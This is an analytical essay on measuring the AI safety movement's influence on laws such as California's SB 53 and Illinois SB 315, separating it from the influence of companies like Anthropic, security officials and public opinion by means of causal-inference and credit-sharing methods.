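# Separating the AI safety movement's political influence from that of allied companies, security officials and public opinion

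## What counts as influence, and who is pushing AI safety policy

The AI safety movement consists of the organisations, people and funders who seek public policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as mass deaths from AI-assisted weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. It rarely pushes for a measure alone. Some AI companies, national security officials and large majorities in opinion polls often back the same measures for their own reasons. An ally is any actor outside the movement that supports one of the same measures, whatever its motive. Separating the movement's influence from that of its allies means asking how much of what became law would have passed without the movement.

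California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows why it is hard to separate the AI safety movement's influence from that of others. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have more than \$500 million in annual revenue and use more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who disclose dangers.

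State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill together with its author): Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill. The public also supported the general idea. In *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), a poll of 1,601 Californians that summer, 77% agreed that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they will prevent harm.

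Accounts of who caused SB 53 differ. Economic Security California Action thanked Senator Scott Wiener and a "broad coalition of allies", including its two co-sponsors. Newsom's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), credits a working group of experts that he had convened and mentions neither the sponsors nor Anthropic. Wiener's office described the bill as writing into law what AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily, which would make the companies' earlier conduct part of the cause. None of these accounts is obviously wrong, and several could be true at once.

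Three other state measures provide points of comparison:

- SB 1047, SB 53's predecessor in California, would have imposed audits, a shutdown capability and liability for catastrophic harm on developers of the most powerful models; Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
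- Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Defining influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, follows the political scientist Jack Nagel in defining influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, similarly say that an influential actor brings the outcome closer to its "ideal point", the result it most prefers.

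A toy version makes the causal part explicit. Put the strictness of a law on a scale from 0 to 10. Let $P$ be what the sponsors want, $Y_1$ the law that passes with the sponsors at work, and $Y_0$ the law that would have passed if they had stayed at home. Then

$$\text{influence} = |P - Y_0| - |P - Y_1|.$$

Say the sponsors want an 8 and get a 5. If the legislature would have passed a 5 without them, their influence is zero. If it would have passed a 1, their influence is 4. The law and the sponsors are identical in both cases, and the whole difference lies in $Y_0$, which nobody ever gets to observe. (A real bill has many provisions, so a single scale is crude. Dür points out that a group which wins on only a fifth of the issues may have won on every issue it cares about.)

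People often measure one of four easier quantities instead of influence. The most common is success, which researchers also call preference attainment. It depends only on $|P - Y_1|$, the distance between what the actor wanted and the law that resulted. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) explain in *Lobbying Influence* that a group can get everything it wanted because somebody more powerful wanted the same thing. A group can also have influence and still lose, if it would have lost by more without fighting.

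Access is contact with decision-makers, and SB 53's sponsors clearly had it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a statement in which Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, spoke of having "worked with Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom". But meeting decision-makers doesn't necessarily change their minds, and access is only one route to influence. Dür and De Bièvre list three others: helping to select officials, campaigning to shift public opinion, and the structural power of firms whose investment a government fears losing.

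Counts of lobbying activity are weak evidence of influence. The Assembly committee's list of registered supporters for SB 53 has 56 entries, three of which are Encode under slightly different names. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they hardly lobbied. Some groups also lobby mainly to attract members or keep the ones they have.

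Influence can also be measured by reputation. Oeri et al. asked 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy to name the influential ones. They also measured preference attainment by comparing the organisations' stated positions on 44 items in two major bills with what parliament adopted. The two measures showed no common trend. Organisations with bigger political budgets had stronger reputations and rated their own influence higher, but they were less likely to get their way on any given item. A study of whether money buys influence in AI policy could therefore reach opposite answers from the same data, depending on the measure used. The Swiss result does not show which answer would be right for AI.

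### The actors

The movement's policy organisations include the Secure AI Project, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. Research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI registered support for SB 53. Much of the movement's money comes from a few philanthropic sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

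Even the sponsors of SB 53 include both movement groups and allies. Economic Security California Action looks more like an ally than a part of the movement, because it works on economic policy and its statement on the signing focused on CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill also initiates. The labour unions, privacy advocates and parents' organisations on the committee's list also look more like allies.

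Anthropic was the first large AI developer to back SB 53, KQED reported in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google as lobbying against it. But none of the three appears among the registered opponents in the Assembly committee's analysis, which are trade associations and business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step". A researcher who codes company positions from one source at one date can easily get them wrong.

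National security officials include staff at defence and intelligence agencies and at the government institutes that test AI models. Their concerns overlap with the movement's. For example, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. No security agency registered support for the bill, so if these officials influenced it, they did so in some other way.

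The public's influence is the hardest to measure because it works mostly through what politicians believe about public opinion. Support for regulation is broad, and not only in California. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (July 2026) reported that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters favoured proposals that would set up a commission to help regulate AI companies. Voters who support regulation do not necessarily share the movement's priorities. In the survey by Klaus and colleagues, 72% of Californians counted loss of privacy among their greatest worries about AI, while 38% counted its use in building chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Advocates also commission some of the polling. Economic Security Project Action, which was campaigning for SB 1047, reported 80% support for the bill among registered voters nationwide in *New YouGov National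 Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

People disagree about where the movement ends and the companies begin, and nearly all of the dispute concerns Anthropic. Several of Anthropic's founders and many of its staff came from the movement or share the movement's worries. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety work, were early investors. One could therefore call Anthropic the movement's commercial wing and credit the movement with whatever the company achieves.

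The politics of SB 1047 count against treating Anthropic as part of the AI safety movement. In August 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,000 California voters on changes to the bill that Anthropic had requested. The institute's *Poll* announced that voters opposed "Anthropic's attempts to water it down". Since other advocates had to campaign against Anthropic, it can't simply be counted as one of them. It also sells the product under regulation, which gives it commercial interests that a non-profit lacks. It makes more sense to count companies separately, even where their people came from the movement, and to require evidence that the movement affected a company. Where advocates did persuade a company, and the company then moved a legislature, the company is a *mediator*, a step through which the advocates' influence passed. Counting it as a rival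 cause would then understate the movement's influence, while counting it as part of the movement from the start would credit the movement with things the company did for its own reasons.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Researchers have three standard methods, all developed for other fields, including European trade policy, farm policy and energy. For a long time the results were meagre. *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025) concludes that this has changed in the past decade, as researchers have used better data and designs to document real effects of lobbying through exchange with officials, persuasion and the mobilisation of citizens or coalitions. The review covers lobbying in general, so it supports the view that advocacy *can* move policy but does not show whether AI safety advocacy did.

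The first method, scoring preference attainment, compares what each actor wanted with the outcome across many issues. Its great strength is that it can detect influence that left no visible trace, such as a secret conversation that changed a law. Its weakness is that $Y_0$ is missing, so some researchers use an observable starting point instead. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, whose work Dür describes, studied 15 European Commission proposals and asked whether governments' final positions were closer to a group's ideal than the lead ministry's initial position had been. This substitutes the initial position for $Y_0$ in the formula above, which works only if the ministry had not already adjusted that position to suit the group. SB 53 has the same problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* records that the bill's sponsors were already in place when it covered only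 whistleblowers and CalCompute, so even that early draft does not show what would have happened without them.

A second approach, known as "attributed influence", is to survey the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts. Respondents can take every channel into account, including ones a researcher would never think to look for, but they report perceptions and often have reasons to distort them. A group may exaggerate its role to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür gives an example from European trade policy, where non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence and business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. The statements that followed SB 53's signing are the least reliable kind of attributed influence, because everyone who made one was assigning credit in public.

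Process tracing uses documents, timing and interviews to reconstruct the steps from a cause to an outcome within one case, so that a researcher can test rival explanations. In the case of SB 53, Encode AI (2025) welcomed amendments in July that widened the bill and drew on the working group's recommendations. The last amendments came on 5 September, and Anthropic (2025) published its endorsement on 8 September, so the endorsement itself cannot have shaped the text. It could still have swayed votes in the legislature or Newsom's decision to sign, and Anthropic may have discussed the draft with Wiener's office in private long before.

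The method is also weak on that last possibility. Lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the chain, and a strict researcher who finds no evidence for a step may conclude that it never happened. The working group illustrates the problem. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, its members included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, but its recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. The movement's arguments may have reached the experts by then, or the experts may have arrived at similar ideas by themselves. A researcher whose paper trail starts with the group's final report cannot tell which happened.

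Dür concludes that process tracing is likely to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and he recommends combining them. This is sensible, but the two errors may not be similar in size, and he admits that he has no rule for what to do when the methods disagree. For a law like SB 53, combining the methods gives a rough range, from what researchers can prove from documents about the sponsors' part to everything in the law that the sponsors wanted. Even the high end may be too low, because a simple comparison of wishes and results doesn't count a group's success in preventing a weaker law.

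## Why shared support hides the cause

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House followed by 110 to 0. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill throughout. The Secure AI Project supported its audit requirement. Late amendments specified who may carry out the audits and delayed them by a year. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes those amendments to requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. This record doesn't show which supporters the bill needed. The advocates may have persuaded the companies, an alarming new model may have led everyone to support the bill at the same time, or the bill may have had twice the support it required.

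Researchers draw such possibilities as causal diagrams. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Four arrangements could each produce the agreement seen in Illinois:

- Common cause: a dangerous model release → advocacy; release → company support; release → law. No arrow runs from advocacy to the law.
- Mediator: advocacy → company support → law. There may also be an arrow straight from advocacy to the law.
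- Independent allies: advocacy → law; company support → law. No arrow connects the allies, and nothing further back moves both of them.
- Overdetermination: the arrows are the same as for independent allies, but either ally alone is enough to pass the law.

In all four arrangements, an observer sees an active movement, a supportive company and a new law. The arrangements differ in what would have happened if the advocates had not campaigned. Under a common cause or overdetermination, the same law would have passed anyway. With a mediator, the company might have kept quiet and the bill might have failed. With independent allies, the outcome depends on how much each one adds, which the arrows do not show. This is also why overdetermination needs its own entry, even though it has no separate diagram. Real bills probably involve a mix of all four.

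### A release that moves everyone

Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest recent candidate for a common cause. The Trump administration had defined its AI policy largely by opposition to Joe Biden's. In May 2026, Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* described the administration as close to adopting many of the same policies because of concern about Mythos's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, spoke of proving models safe before release "just like an FDA drug". In April, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. Illinois legislators debated SB 315 that same spring.

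An invented example shows how badly such an event can mislead. In it, 100 legislative sessions each consider one AI safety bill, and a dangerous model is released before half of them. Advocacy is intense in 80% of the sessions that follow a release and in 20% of the others. Bills pass 50% of the time after a release and 10% of the time otherwise, regardless of advocacy.

| Invented sessions | Number | Bills passed |
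|---|---|---|
| Release, intense advocacy | 40 | 20 |
| Release, little advocacy | 10 | 5 |
| No release, intense advocacy | 10 | 1 |
| No release, little advocacy | 40 | 4 |

With intense advocacy, 21 of 50 bills pass (42%), compared with 9 of 50 (18%) with little advocacy. A researcher who didn't know about the releases would credit the advocates with the entire gap of 24 percentage points.

A standard formula gives the size of this mistake. Let $Y$ be 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, let $D$ be 1 if advocacy is intense, and let $Z$ be 1 after a release. Suppose that the full relationship is

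$$Y = a + \tau D + \gamma Z + e,$$

where $a$ is a constant, $\tau$ is the true effect of advocacy, $\gamma$ is the effect of a release and $e$ is everything else, unrelated to $D$ and $Z$. A researcher who leaves out $Z$ estimates the effect of advocacy as the covariance of $D$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $D$. Substituting the full equation for $Y$ gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(D,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(D)} = \tau + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{cov}(D,Z)}{\operatorname{var}(D)} = \tau + \gamma\delta.$$

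The estimated effect equals the true effect plus the effect of the omitted factor times its association with advocacy, $\delta$. Releases came before 80% of the intense campaigns and 20% of the weak ones, so $\delta$ is 0.6. The true effect is zero and a release adds 40 points, so the estimate is $0 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$, which is the gap in the table. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) derives the same result while accounting for other measured factors. Economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula, after work from 1938 (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022).

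Researchers can use the formula even when nobody can measure $Z$. They commonly "sign the bias" by reasoning about the direction of each part, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes. If a release helps bills and also attracts advocates, the estimate is too high. If advocates put most of their effort into hostile legislatures, their effort is negatively associated with favourable conditions and the estimate is too low.

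There is good reason to expect estimates of lobbying's influence to be too high, because groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013) make this point in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* and regard omitted variables as a pervasive problem in the field. Dür gives public opinion as another example, since a group will look more influential than it is when the public already shares its position. This research covers other policy fields, but I can't see why AI advocates would be less inclined to lobby where they expect to win.

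The formula also limits how much an omitted factor can explain. The association $\delta$ cannot exceed 1 when both factors are either present or absent, so a factor that explains the whole 24-point gap must raise the chance of passage by at least 24 points. Cinelli and Hazlett extend this idea with a "robustness value", the minimum strength an omitted factor would need to overturn a result. They found formal checks of this kind, called sensitivity analyses, in only four of 64 papers that used a causal design other than a randomised experiment and appeared in three leading political science journals in 2017.

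Controlling for the release solves the problem in the invented example. Half the bills pass in sessions that followed a release and a tenth pass in other sessions, whatever the advocates do. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) treats a common cause of this kind as the textbook case of a variable to control for. Mythos is harder to control for because it reached every American legislature in the same month, so no state in the summer of 2026 can serve as a comparison without it. De Figueiredo and Richter stress that researchers need shocks that hit different groups at different times. A national shock allows only a before-and-after comparison, which also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

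Mythos also did not settle what the government would do. The executive order that followed in June left testing voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing one source, that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had secured the voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. So a release can get a policy considered and still leave people room to influence what the government adopts. Mythos was not independent of politics either, since Anthropic built it and publicised its dangers. If the company did so partly to move policy, the "common cause" was itself an exercise of company influence.

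### Studying only the laws that passed

Thirty bills passed in the invented sessions, and 21 of them (70%) had intense advocacy behind them. A researcher who studied only those 30 laws would hear true accounts of the advocates' meetings and drafts but would miss the 29 intense campaigns that failed.

Most bills fail in real legislatures too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use, and 20 of them passed their legislatures or became law that year. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites a broader count by the tracking firm MultiState, in which states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. A list of successes can give a very different impression. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026)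 counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026.

Useful comparisons for SB 53 include little-known bills in other states. Legislators in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois introduced similar measures on catastrophic risk in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A year later, Illinois became the third state to pass one. Crediting California's sponsors would require knowing how hard advocates worked in Rhode Island and Michigan.

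Looking only at enacted laws also distorts research on how strict bills are. Suppose that strong campaigns produce stricter bills and that governors veto the strictest. SB 1047 then drops out of the data while SB 53 stays in, so the data understate how much strong campaigns increased strictness. Cinelli and colleagues class this as selection bias, because the researcher has chosen cases by a consequence of the outcome being studied. They note, however, that if the supposed cause has no effect, this kind of selection will not by itself create the appearance of one. That would not hold here if advocacy also changed a bill's chance of passing in some other way.

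The same problem arises with single provisions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of talks in which industry was heavily involved. Illinois kept its audits over the opposition of several technology trade groups. Someone who read only the Illinois statute would see that supporters of audits won there, but not that they lost in New York. Comparing the two states is more informative, but New York negotiated before Mythos and Illinois voted after it, so the comparison cannot show whether advocates, companies or the new model caused the different outcomes.

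Studying well-known political conflicts does not solve this problem. Dür observes that published case studies tend to cover especially contentious decisions, which attract the most public attention. A collection of such cases would leave out any success achieved with little publicity.

### When allies need each other

Now drop the common cause and suppose that advocates and a company both really affect a bill. In a second invented example, the chance of passage depends on who supports it:

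| Chance of passage (invented) | No company support | Company support |
|---|---|---|
| No advocacy | 5% | 15% |
| Advocacy | 15% | 60% |

The advocates' but-for effect is the difference between the chance of passage with them and without them. If the company stays out, they raise the chance from 5% to 15%, an effect of 10 points. If the company supports the bill, they raise it from 15% to 60%, an effect of 45 points. The company's effect is likewise 10 points without the advocates and 45 points with them. Each ally has a much larger effect when the other is present, perhaps because legislators want both a public-interest argument and reassurance that the industry can tolerate the bill.

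Research on university lobbying has found a pattern of this kind. De Figueiredo and Richter describe John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman's study of American universities that lobbied Congress for earmarks (funds reserved for particular recipients). Lobbying had a statistically significant effect on the size of a university's earmarks only when its own legislator sat on an appropriations committee.

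The but-for effects of two allies can add up to more or less than their joint effect. If removing either ally would lower the chance of passage by 45 points, their separate effects total 90, even though together they raised the chance by only 55. If passage is overdetermined, so that either ally alone would guarantee it, removing one changes nothing. Each then has a but-for effect of zero, even though the bill would fail if both were removed.

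SB 315 passed 110 to 0, so it could have lost several supporters and still passed. But that margin may hide how much some of them mattered earlier. Sponsors had already amended the bill at the request of Republicans and Anthropic, and without those bargains the vote might have been much closer. An actor whose support wasn't needed on the day of the vote could therefore have been necessary two weeks before.

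The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the joint result so that the shares do add up. It imagines the allies joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If the advocates join first, they add 10 points and the company then adds 45. If the company joins first, the numbers swap. Each ally's share is therefore

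$$\frac{10 + 45}{2} = 27.5 \text{ points},$$

and the two shares sum to the full 55. In the overdetermined case, where passage goes from impossible to certain as soon as anyone joins, each ally gets 50 points instead of zero.

This rule for sharing credit can give different results for the same facts, depending on who counts as one actor. SB 53, for example, had three sponsors. Suppose a bill needs the support of all three and a company to pass. The sponsors together get half the credit if they count as one actor, but three-quarters if they count separately, because each of the four actors then gets a quarter.

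### When advocates persuade the company

The Shapley calculation also takes the company's support as given, though advocates may have helped to produce it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and required the government to get a court's approval before blocking a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that it made him "viscerally angry". Within days Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

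The timing makes it plausible that advocates changed the company's position, although lawmakers or state officials may have complained in private too. The announced change was narrower than the criticism, which also covered the lack of standards for outside evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. This is evidence only for the first arrow in the mediator diagram, from advocates to the company. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's revised wording changes any law, or what the company's own reasons are for supporting regulation.

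To see what a mediator does to the numbers, keep the passage chances from the second example and let advocacy raise the chance of company support from 20% to 80%. Without advocacy, the bill's chance of passing is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 7\%.$$

With advocacy it is

$$0.2 \times 15\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 51\%.$$

The total effect of advocacy is therefore 44 points. Some of that would remain even if the company ignored the advocates completely. Its chance of supporting the bill would then stay at 20%, and with advocacy the bill would pass $0.8 \times 15\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 24\%$ of the time. The direct effect is 24 minus 7, or 17 points, and the other 27 points run through the company. (This split has a convention built into it. If company support is held at 80% instead, the direct effect is 38 points and only 6 run through the company, because advocacy is worth more when the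 company is already there.)

A researcher who controls for company support treats the company as a rival cause, which leaves out part of the movement's influence. Using the same numbers, suppose that half of the bills have advocacy behind them. Comparing bills with and without advocacy then gives a difference of 45 points among those with company support and 10 among the others. The two groups are equally large, so the researcher reports an average of 27.5 points, missing 16.5 of the 44. (The average matches the Shapley share only because these numbers are symmetrical.) Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for a mediator for this reason, and add that controlling for one of its consequences causes some of the same bias. Whether the company testified for the bill would be one such consequence.

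Controlling for a mediator can also introduce a bias that has nothing to do with the company. Some states may be friendlier to regulation than others in ways that nobody has measured, and a researcher might compare only the bills that the company declined to support. A state is probably hostile to regulation if advocates campaigned hard there and the company still refused, but the refusal is much weaker evidence of hostility if nobody campaigned. The researcher would then be comparing advocacy in hostile states with no advocacy in ordinary ones, and could conclude that advocacy backfires.

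Political scientists call this post-treatment bias. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that the bias can go in any direction and be of any size. It also reports that 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals had controlled for or selected on something that the experiment could have changed. Experimenters should find this error easy to avoid because they know exactly when their treatment began, but researchers who study AI laws rarely know when advocacy began.

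Company support is especially hard to control for because it can be both a confounder and a mediator. Anthropic may favour a bill for its own reasons, which encourages advocates to campaign for it, and the campaign may then strengthen Anthropic's support. An analysis that omits company support credits advocates with the effect of Anthropic's existing support, but one that controls for it removes any influence they had by persuading the company. Controlling only for the company's position before the campaign partly solves this problem. But that position may reflect years of earlier contact with the movement, so the estimate of the movement's influence depends on the study's starting date. A study of one campaign should take Anthropic's earlier views as given, but a study of the movement's whole history should not.

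### What "how much credit" can mean

Two analysts could accept every number in the second example and still credit the advocates with anywhere from 10 to 45 points, because they would be answering different questions.

| Question | Answer in the invented example | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| How much does advocacy raise the chance of passage, counting any company it persuades? | Total effect: 44 points | A funder deciding whether to pay for the advocacy |
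| How much does advocacy add once the company's position is fixed? | But-for effect: 10 points without the company, 45 with it | A campaigner choosing between bills after the company has announced its position |
| How much would advocacy achieve if the company stopped listening to advocates? | Direct effect: 17 points | A movement worried about depending on one company |
| How should the allies divide a joint result without counting it twice? | Shapley share: 27.5 points each | An evaluator comparing the partners in a coalition |

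A historian usually wants to know whether a particular law would have failed without the advocates. Suppose 100 bills had support from both advocates and a company, and 60 passed. Suppose also that 15 would have passed without the advocates if the company would have supported them anyway, but just 5 if the company supported them only because the advocates persuaded it. Assuming that advocacy never sinks a bill, 45 of the 60 laws (75%) would have failed without the advocates in the first case, and 55 (92%) in the second. The historian therefore needs to know why the company supported the bill.

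## Why AI companies support safety measures

An AI company's support for a safety law has four possible explanations. Its leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe. The law may give the company a commercial advantage, for example by costing its rivals more than it costs the company. The movement may have persuaded the company, or the company may already share the movement's views because its founders came from it. Or the company may expect some law to pass anyway and back the version it dislikes least.

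| Explanation | When support should come | What the company should ask for | What it should do if the measure becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Early, even if the bill looks likely to fail | Rules against catastrophic risk that also bind the company itself | Keep supporting it, within limits |
| Commercial advantage | When rules would burden rivals more or make conflicting rules uniform | Rules that it already meets | Withdraw once the cost outweighs the advantage |
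| Persuasion or shared origins | After contact with advocates, or from the start if origins are shared | Ideas that advocates developed first | Keep supporting it if the conviction is deep |
| Accommodation | Once some law looks likely | A narrower version of the likely law | Try to weaken it, and drop it if a way out appears |

Sincere concern is hard to separate from persuasion because an executive whom advocates persuaded in 2015 may be sincerely worried in 2025. A company's support for a costly law can show that it cares about a risk without showing who persuaded it to care.

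### Real and strategic preferences

Historians of the American welfare state have had the same problem interpreting business support. Employers' groups often endorsed new social programmes shortly before they passed. The political scientist Peter Swenson concluded that employers wanted the programmes, partly because large firms that already paid for benefits could compete better with small ones if the state took over the cost. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, replied that such support may be "strategic", meaning that an actor asks for the best it thinks it can get, which may be far from what it wants.

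The scale of strictness from 0 to 10 makes the difference precise. Suppose that there is no law yet (0), that a company's ideal is a 2, and that it expects a 7 to pass. If backing a compromise would bring the law down to 5, the company should back it, but it would still rather have no law at all. Let $p$ be the company's ideal, $x$ the bill it supports, $L$ the law it expects otherwise and $S$ the status quo. Its support is strategic when

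$$|x-p| < |L-p| \quad\text{and}\quad |x-p| > |S-p|.$$

The distances here are 3, 5 and 2, so both conditions hold. An observer who sees the company endorse a 5 and a 5 become law could easily conclude that the company got what it wanted.

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, looked for such cases in the history of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans that became law in 1965. He compared what the same people said before and after their political prospects changed, and what they said to different audiences. In January 1964 a witness for the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that more than 90% of the elderly already had adequate care. The Democrats won that November's election by a landslide, and in May 1965 the same witness agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for care.

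The National Association of Manufacturers likewise urged its members to support a Republican alternative, while its private records show that it was discussing what to do if Medicare was "inevitable". In a poll it took in January 1965, its members almost unanimously opposed Medicare in any form. Swenson had cited a letter in which one of the association's staff praised the alternative for five features. Broockman points out that all five were comparisons with the government's plan rather than with having no programme.

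Swenson held to his view in *Misrepresented Interests*, arguing that the official positions of national business organisations are poor evidence of what businesses thought, and that many businesses supported moderate reform. Chapin (2019) agreed, adding that associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. Broockman's poll is good evidence against this for one association, though its members may not have been typical of business. Both sides agree that official statements can mislead, which matters for AI because much of the industry's opposition comes through trade associations.

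A company may also hide its support for a bill. Broockman lists four reasons to misstate a preference: to back the best feasible outcome, to gain access to negotiations, to shape later politics, and to win further concessions by holding out. Holding out would make a company look more hostile to a bill than it is.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle named the best-known model of commercial support for regulation "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers wanted the ban because it sent them customers.

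The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the model to AI. In its account, "Baptist" groups influence how legislators understand an unfamiliar technology, which makes legislators more inclined towards controls. Industry lobbyists then shape the rules in their own favour, and established companies gain by raising their rivals' costs. If this is right, the movement has more influence over whether a law exists and the companies have more over what it contains, without either having to persuade the other.

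SB 53 only partly fits the model. Its revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the strictest rules. Among large developers, those without serious safety plans have the most to lose. Anthropic would gain if the law made them catch up, but a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want them to.

Companies can also support safety measures for commercial reasons unrelated to their rivals. Hacker and Pierson describe how American employers came to want compensation for workplace injuries because lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation.

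### Anthropic's record

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood. It wanted legislators to:

- drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division;
- stop the state from suing over the contents of a safety plan before any harm had occurred, except where a catastrophe was imminent;
- allow 15 days rather than 72 hours for reporting incidents;
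- narrow the protections for whistleblowers.

Anthropic also proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model. This went beyond the companies' voluntary commitments, although Anthropic described it as mostly clarifying existing law. Anthropic promised to support the bill only if legislators made every change it proposed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill, a position consistent with bargaining for more.

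Legislators adopted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It stopped short of endorsing the bill and still objected to the 72-hour deadline and to parts of the audit system. Anthropic was comparing the bill with having no law, which the manufacturers never did in their letter on Medicare, so its letter is better evidence of a real preference. Some later accounts make the company sound more hostile than the August letter does. For example, Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that it publicly opposed the bill.

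The change between July and August doesn't show which explanation is right. The bill became milder and moved closer to passing at the same time, so a company could have warmed to it out of sincerity, self-interest or acceptance of defeat.

A better test came in mid-2025, when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI. A company that supported state rules only because they seemed inevitable should have welcomed the ban. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, OpenAI and Google pushed for the ban, while Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country could not wait for Congress. The Senate removed the ban that July. Anthropic's opposition is hard to explain as accommodation to rules it thought inevitable, though it could still have had commercial reasons, since it sells itself as the safe choice.

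Anthropic did not support every state bill. Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised New York's RAISE Act in 2025. The act has the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had asked California to drop, whereas California's SB 53 allows 15 days.

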